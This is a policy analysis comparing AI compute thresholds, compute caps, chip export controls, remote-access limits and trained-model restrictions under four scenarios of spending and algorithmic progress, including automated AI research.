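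Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent computing, as banks do with account holders. These checks would work better for training than for inference, because a large training run usually has one identifiable customer, while inference involves a huge number of small, often automated requests. A user can spread requests over many accounts, and anyone with an open-weight model can avoid the provider. Inspecting every request would also expose what people ask, including medical and legal questions.

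For this reason, Caputo wants regulation to stay focused on companies, and he warns that a government able to monitor AI use in detail could abuse that power. He suggests more transparency from leading developers and more expert staff for regulators. Where there are too many developers to watch individually, regulators could follow advances in each area of research and assess similar models as a group.

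A less intrusive option would adapt a proposal for training that Ansari describes, in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and flag customers approaching a limit, without looking at their data or code. Applied to inference, this could reveal a customer running thousands of automated researchers. But the three-day job on one server uses only about 570 chip-hours, and a limit low enough to flag it would also flag many ordinary businesses.

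## Which restrictions work under which cost trend?

How well a restriction works depends on whether leading developers keep spending more, how fast training methods improve, and who can use the improvements. Forecasts of all three are unreliable, so this section compares the restrictions under several possible trends.

### Four cost trends

In the open growth scenario, spending on the largest training runs keeps rising at its recent rate, and better methods spread to everyone. In the closed growth scenario, spending rises just as fast, but the leading companies keep their methods secret. In the stalled spending scenario, developers run short of money, power or chips, but methods keep improving. In the automated research scenario, AI systems do much of the work of improving methods, and progress speeds up sharply.

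| Trend | Annual growth in frontier spending | Annual fall in compute needed, for leaders | Annual fall in compute needed, for followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open growth | 3.5-fold | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Closed growth | 3.5-fold | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| Stalled spending | none | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Automated research | 3.5-fold | 60-fold | 60-fold |

The spending figure is Epoch AI's estimate for recent years, and the sixfold figure is the central estimate from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. The threefold figure is a little above the long-run rate for small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of text prediction by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year.

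MIRI's estimate of a sixtyfold rate is probably too high for normal progress. Here it represents a speed-up that nobody has measured, equivalent to research running 2.3 times as fast as at the sixfold rate (ln 60 / ln 6).

Chips improve 1.4-fold a year under all four trends, so the leader's training compute grows 1.4-fold a year if spending stalls. While spending rises, it grows about fivefold a year.

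### One capability under all four trends

Suppose the first model with some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a follower can never use more than 10²⁴. The lag formula gives the follower a wait of ln 100 / ln *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which the compute needed for the capability falls each year. The last column repeats the calculation for a more advanced capability that the leader reaches two years from now. These results are illustrations, not forecasts.

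| Trend | Follower's *g* | Wait for today's capability | Wait for the later capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open growth | 6 | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Closed growth | 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Stalled spending | 6 | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Automated research | 60 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

The wait for today's capability depends only on how quickly the follower's methods improve, so it is the same whether the leader's spending rises or stalls. Spending does affect the wait for the later capability. In open growth, the leader trains the later model with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2,500 times the follower's limit. If spending stalls, the leader can use only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the follower's wait hardly grows.

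Secrecy lengthens the second wait because the follower starts further behind and catches up more slowly. After two years, the leader's methods are 36 times as efficient as today's, but the follower's are only nine times as efficient. The follower therefore needs four times as much compute as the leader did, which raises its shortfall to 10,000-fold. The actual wait would be shorter than the calculated 8.4 years, because some methods would leak and followers would work out others.

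Leaders could also automate their research and keep the results to themselves. If their methods improved 60-fold a year and the follower's only sixfold, the follower would still reach today's capability in 2.6 years but would need nearly seven years to reach the later capability.

### Five restrictions compared

Each cell in the table gives a verdict on enforcement, then a length of time. The first column explains what the time measures.

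| Restriction | Open growth | Closed growth | Stalled spending | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (time until it is tenfold out of date) | Enforceable; 15 months | Enforceable but hard to set; 15 months | Enforceable; 15 months | Enforceable with frequent updates; 7 months |
| Compute cap (time until it has to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP) | Difficult; 2.6 years | Difficult; 2.6 years | Less difficult; 2.6 years | Soon unworkable; 1.1 years |
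| Chip export controls (delay from a tenfold cost penalty) | Partly enforceable; 15 months | Partly enforceable; 25 months | Partly enforceable; 15 months or less | Partly enforceable; 7 months |
| Limits on remote access (delay from a six-month setback in compute) | Mostly enforceable; 2 months | Mostly enforceable; 4 months | Mostly enforceable; 2 months | Harder each year; 1 month |
| Limits on trained models (time until a rival with a tenth of the compute trains its own) | Hosted models only; 8–15 months | Hosted models only; 13–25 months | Hosted models only; 8–15 months | Hosted models only; 4–7 months |

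Officials can enforce a compute threshold under any trend because companies cannot easily hide a very large training run, but the threshold does not delay anyone. In closed growth, two models trained with the same compute may differ widely in capability, so officials also need capability tests. If spending stalls, a threshold meant to follow the frontier hardly has to change, but one meant to follow a dangerous capability still has to fall sixfold a year. With automated research, a threshold updated once a year would be wrong by a factor of 60 just before each update. To keep the error below sixfold, officials would have to update it about every five months.

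A compute cap has to fall as fast as the best existing methods, including secret ones, reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Keeping methods secret therefore gives officials no extra time, and it leaves them guessing how far to lower the cap. A cap is easiest to enforce when spending has stalled, because developers give up less by staying below it and officials have fewer new chips to track. Automated research makes enforcement much harder. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 320 H100s for three months, but after a little over a year of automated research, three H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

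The delays for chip export controls assume perfect enforcement and the tenfold cost penalty that Scharre projected for 2027. The delay is longest in closed growth, when Chinese developers cannot use American methods to make up for worse chips. Under stalled spending, the effect depends on what caused the stall. A developer stuck with old chips no longer falls further behind if chips stop improving, but one that loses access to American chips will struggle to replace them if chips are scarce.

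Limits on remote access are easier to enforce than controls on chip sales, because a few sites in Malaysia hold most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But these limits affect only part of China's compute. The table is based on an assumed six-month setback to compute that would otherwise double each year. Clusters just below the November rule's limit also become more useful as methods improve. At the sixtyfold rate, within a year one of them could train a model that takes 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, reaching that point would take 2.3 years.

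For limits on trained models, the shorter times assume that a rival can buy the model's outputs and that distillation cuts the compute the rival needs to a third, while the longer times assume that the rival gets no outputs. Withholding outputs adds seven months at the sixfold rate and a year in closed growth, when rivals have few other ways to learn from the leader. The longer times are probably optimistic, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

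### Is spending slowing?

Judging by Epoch AI's figures, spending has not stalled yet, although local opposition has stopped some construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment to run at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, so $85 billion is about one month of investment.

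Growth in compute could slow within a few years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that the company's compute will grow at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

They also give a reason to doubt that methods would keep improving at the same rate. In their model, progress in methods comes from experiments, which need compute. Over time, the model settles into a simple relationship:

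growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows half as fast, efficiency does too. A sixfold annual gain becomes 2.4-fold, and the follower in the worked example waits five years for today's capability instead of 2.6. A stall would therefore make most restrictions last longer than the table suggests.

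Whitfill and colleagues measure an AI system's capability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a given reliability. If OpenAI's compute follows the company's forecast, they expect AI systems to first succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

They tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. But the test does not cover the part of the model that matters most for restrictions, the link between experiments and better methods. Compute and efficiency both grew steadily in the years they studied, so it is hard to tell how fast efficiency would grow if compute did not. They also assume that extra researchers, whether human or AI, cannot make up for a shortage of experiments.

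Models are still getting cheaper to use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, which the company had released two months earlier. This is the developer's own figure, and it doesn't include the cost of training.

### How much do leading companies still share?

Leading companies reveal little about how they train their best models. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning are largely unpublished, and they found no public data on what companies spend to run AI models for research.

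Anthropic also tries to stop customers from using its models to catch up. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as quoted by a Hacker News user, describes safeguards that make the model less helpful with building frontier language models, for example with designing training infrastructure. Users cannot see when these safeguards are active. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also prevents customers from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic says this makes large-scale distillation harder, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August.

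Other research still reaches the public. DeepSeek has published its methods and models, and *The Closing Window* cites 2026 papers in which leading AI companies describe efficient ways to train one model across many sites.

Followers have also caught up much faster than closed growth would allow. At a threefold annual gain, making up an elevenfold compute shortfall would take 26 months, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in under six months. Open growth therefore better fits the record up to early 2026. The newest barriers to distillation could change this, but they are too recent to have affected it yet.

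### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up AI development by giving its own models a growing share of the work. It also says that no model can yet design and develop its successor alone, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures do not show that AI has doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. Doubling the pace would turn a sixfold annual gain into a 36-fold one, so a smaller speed-up could still matter a great deal for restrictions.

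Anthropic reports that outside testing supported this judgement. One tester, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

This is better evidence than Anthropic had for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. That model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

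There are some signs of faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier rate. But the apparent change depends heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a larger training run could explain part of that model's jump in score.

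Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this happens if

return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Each additional point therefore has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

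The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%.

This result assumes that efficiency only triples each year. If it improves sixfold while research effort triples, the required gain falls to about 9%, the same as the reported gain. With the tenfold estimate that the paper also cites, the required gain is 7%. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as the economists say, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. The available data cannot show whether the actual gain in AI research is above or below the required one. Two of the economists write in a note published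 by METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be brief, because AI may not improve every step. If two steps each take half the compute and AI improves only one, total compute can't fall by more than half. According to the paper, AI should speed up progress first in fields where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. Skill at cyberattacks might therefore improve sooner than most other dangerous capabilities.

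The evidence fits open growth best. Leading companies are becoming more secretive, and AI probably speeds up some of their research, but neither change is yet large enough to count as a different trend.

### Measures that work under several trends

A compute threshold that an agency can raise or lower is useful under all four trends. Suppose AI systems improve methods at the sixtyfold rate for six months and then run out of easy gains. The compute needed for a given capability would fall about eightfold. The agency could make one large cut to the threshold and then return to its usual schedule. However, companies would lobby the agency to keep the threshold high, and each cut would regulate more firms, giving them a reason to object. Congress could limit this pressure by tying changes to published capability test results, though waiting for those results would slow the agency down.

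Reporting is useful under every trend because it helps officials find out which trend they face. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share, including how fast efficiency is improving, how research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A regulator could collect these figures confidentially. Under closed growth, the regulator might have no other way to learn how good the leaders' methods are.

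Reports can mislead, however, when companies choose what to disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether the current share is large. Companies also have reasons to tell regulators that their progress is slow and investors that it is fast. Requiring companies to disclose such figures would help only if outside evaluators could check them, which would probably take more than ten days of access.

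Defences built before a capability spreads are useful even if a restriction fails early. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether attackers get a new model in seven months or 15. However, defenders may not finish in time, especially in biology, because faster AI research shortens the warning period. Faster research may also help defenders, but mostly in software, where attackers would benefit too.

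### Measures that depend on one trend

Limits on trained models gain the most time in closed growth. They arguably matter even more under automated research, because whoever steals a model that does research also gets much of the speed-up. This is a strong reason to protect unreleased models from theft, but a weaker reason to restrict what ordinary customers can use.

A compute cap stays effective only if methods improve slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods improve through experiments that require compute, but a cap on individual training runs would still let developers run as many smaller experiments as they like. This weakens one possible defense of the cap, that it would itself slow research. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the model is right, a limit on total research compute,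 like the one in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow progress in methods more than a cap on training runs would.

Chip export controls and limits on remote access delay the countries they target longest when the methods available to those countries improve slowly. When progress is fast, the delay in months understates the value of these restrictions. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, it has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, whether that gap takes 15 months to close or seven.

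If AI systems do the research, a country's chip supply also limits how many of those systems it can run. A shortage would then slow China's progress in methods as well as its training runs. In the worked example, a follower waits less than two years for the later capability if its methods keep pace with the leader's, but nearly seven if its methods improve sixfold a year while the leader's improve 60-fold. Under automated research, chip controls could therefore gain much more time than the seven months in the table, unless Chinese developers can copy new methods about as fast as American AI systems discover them.
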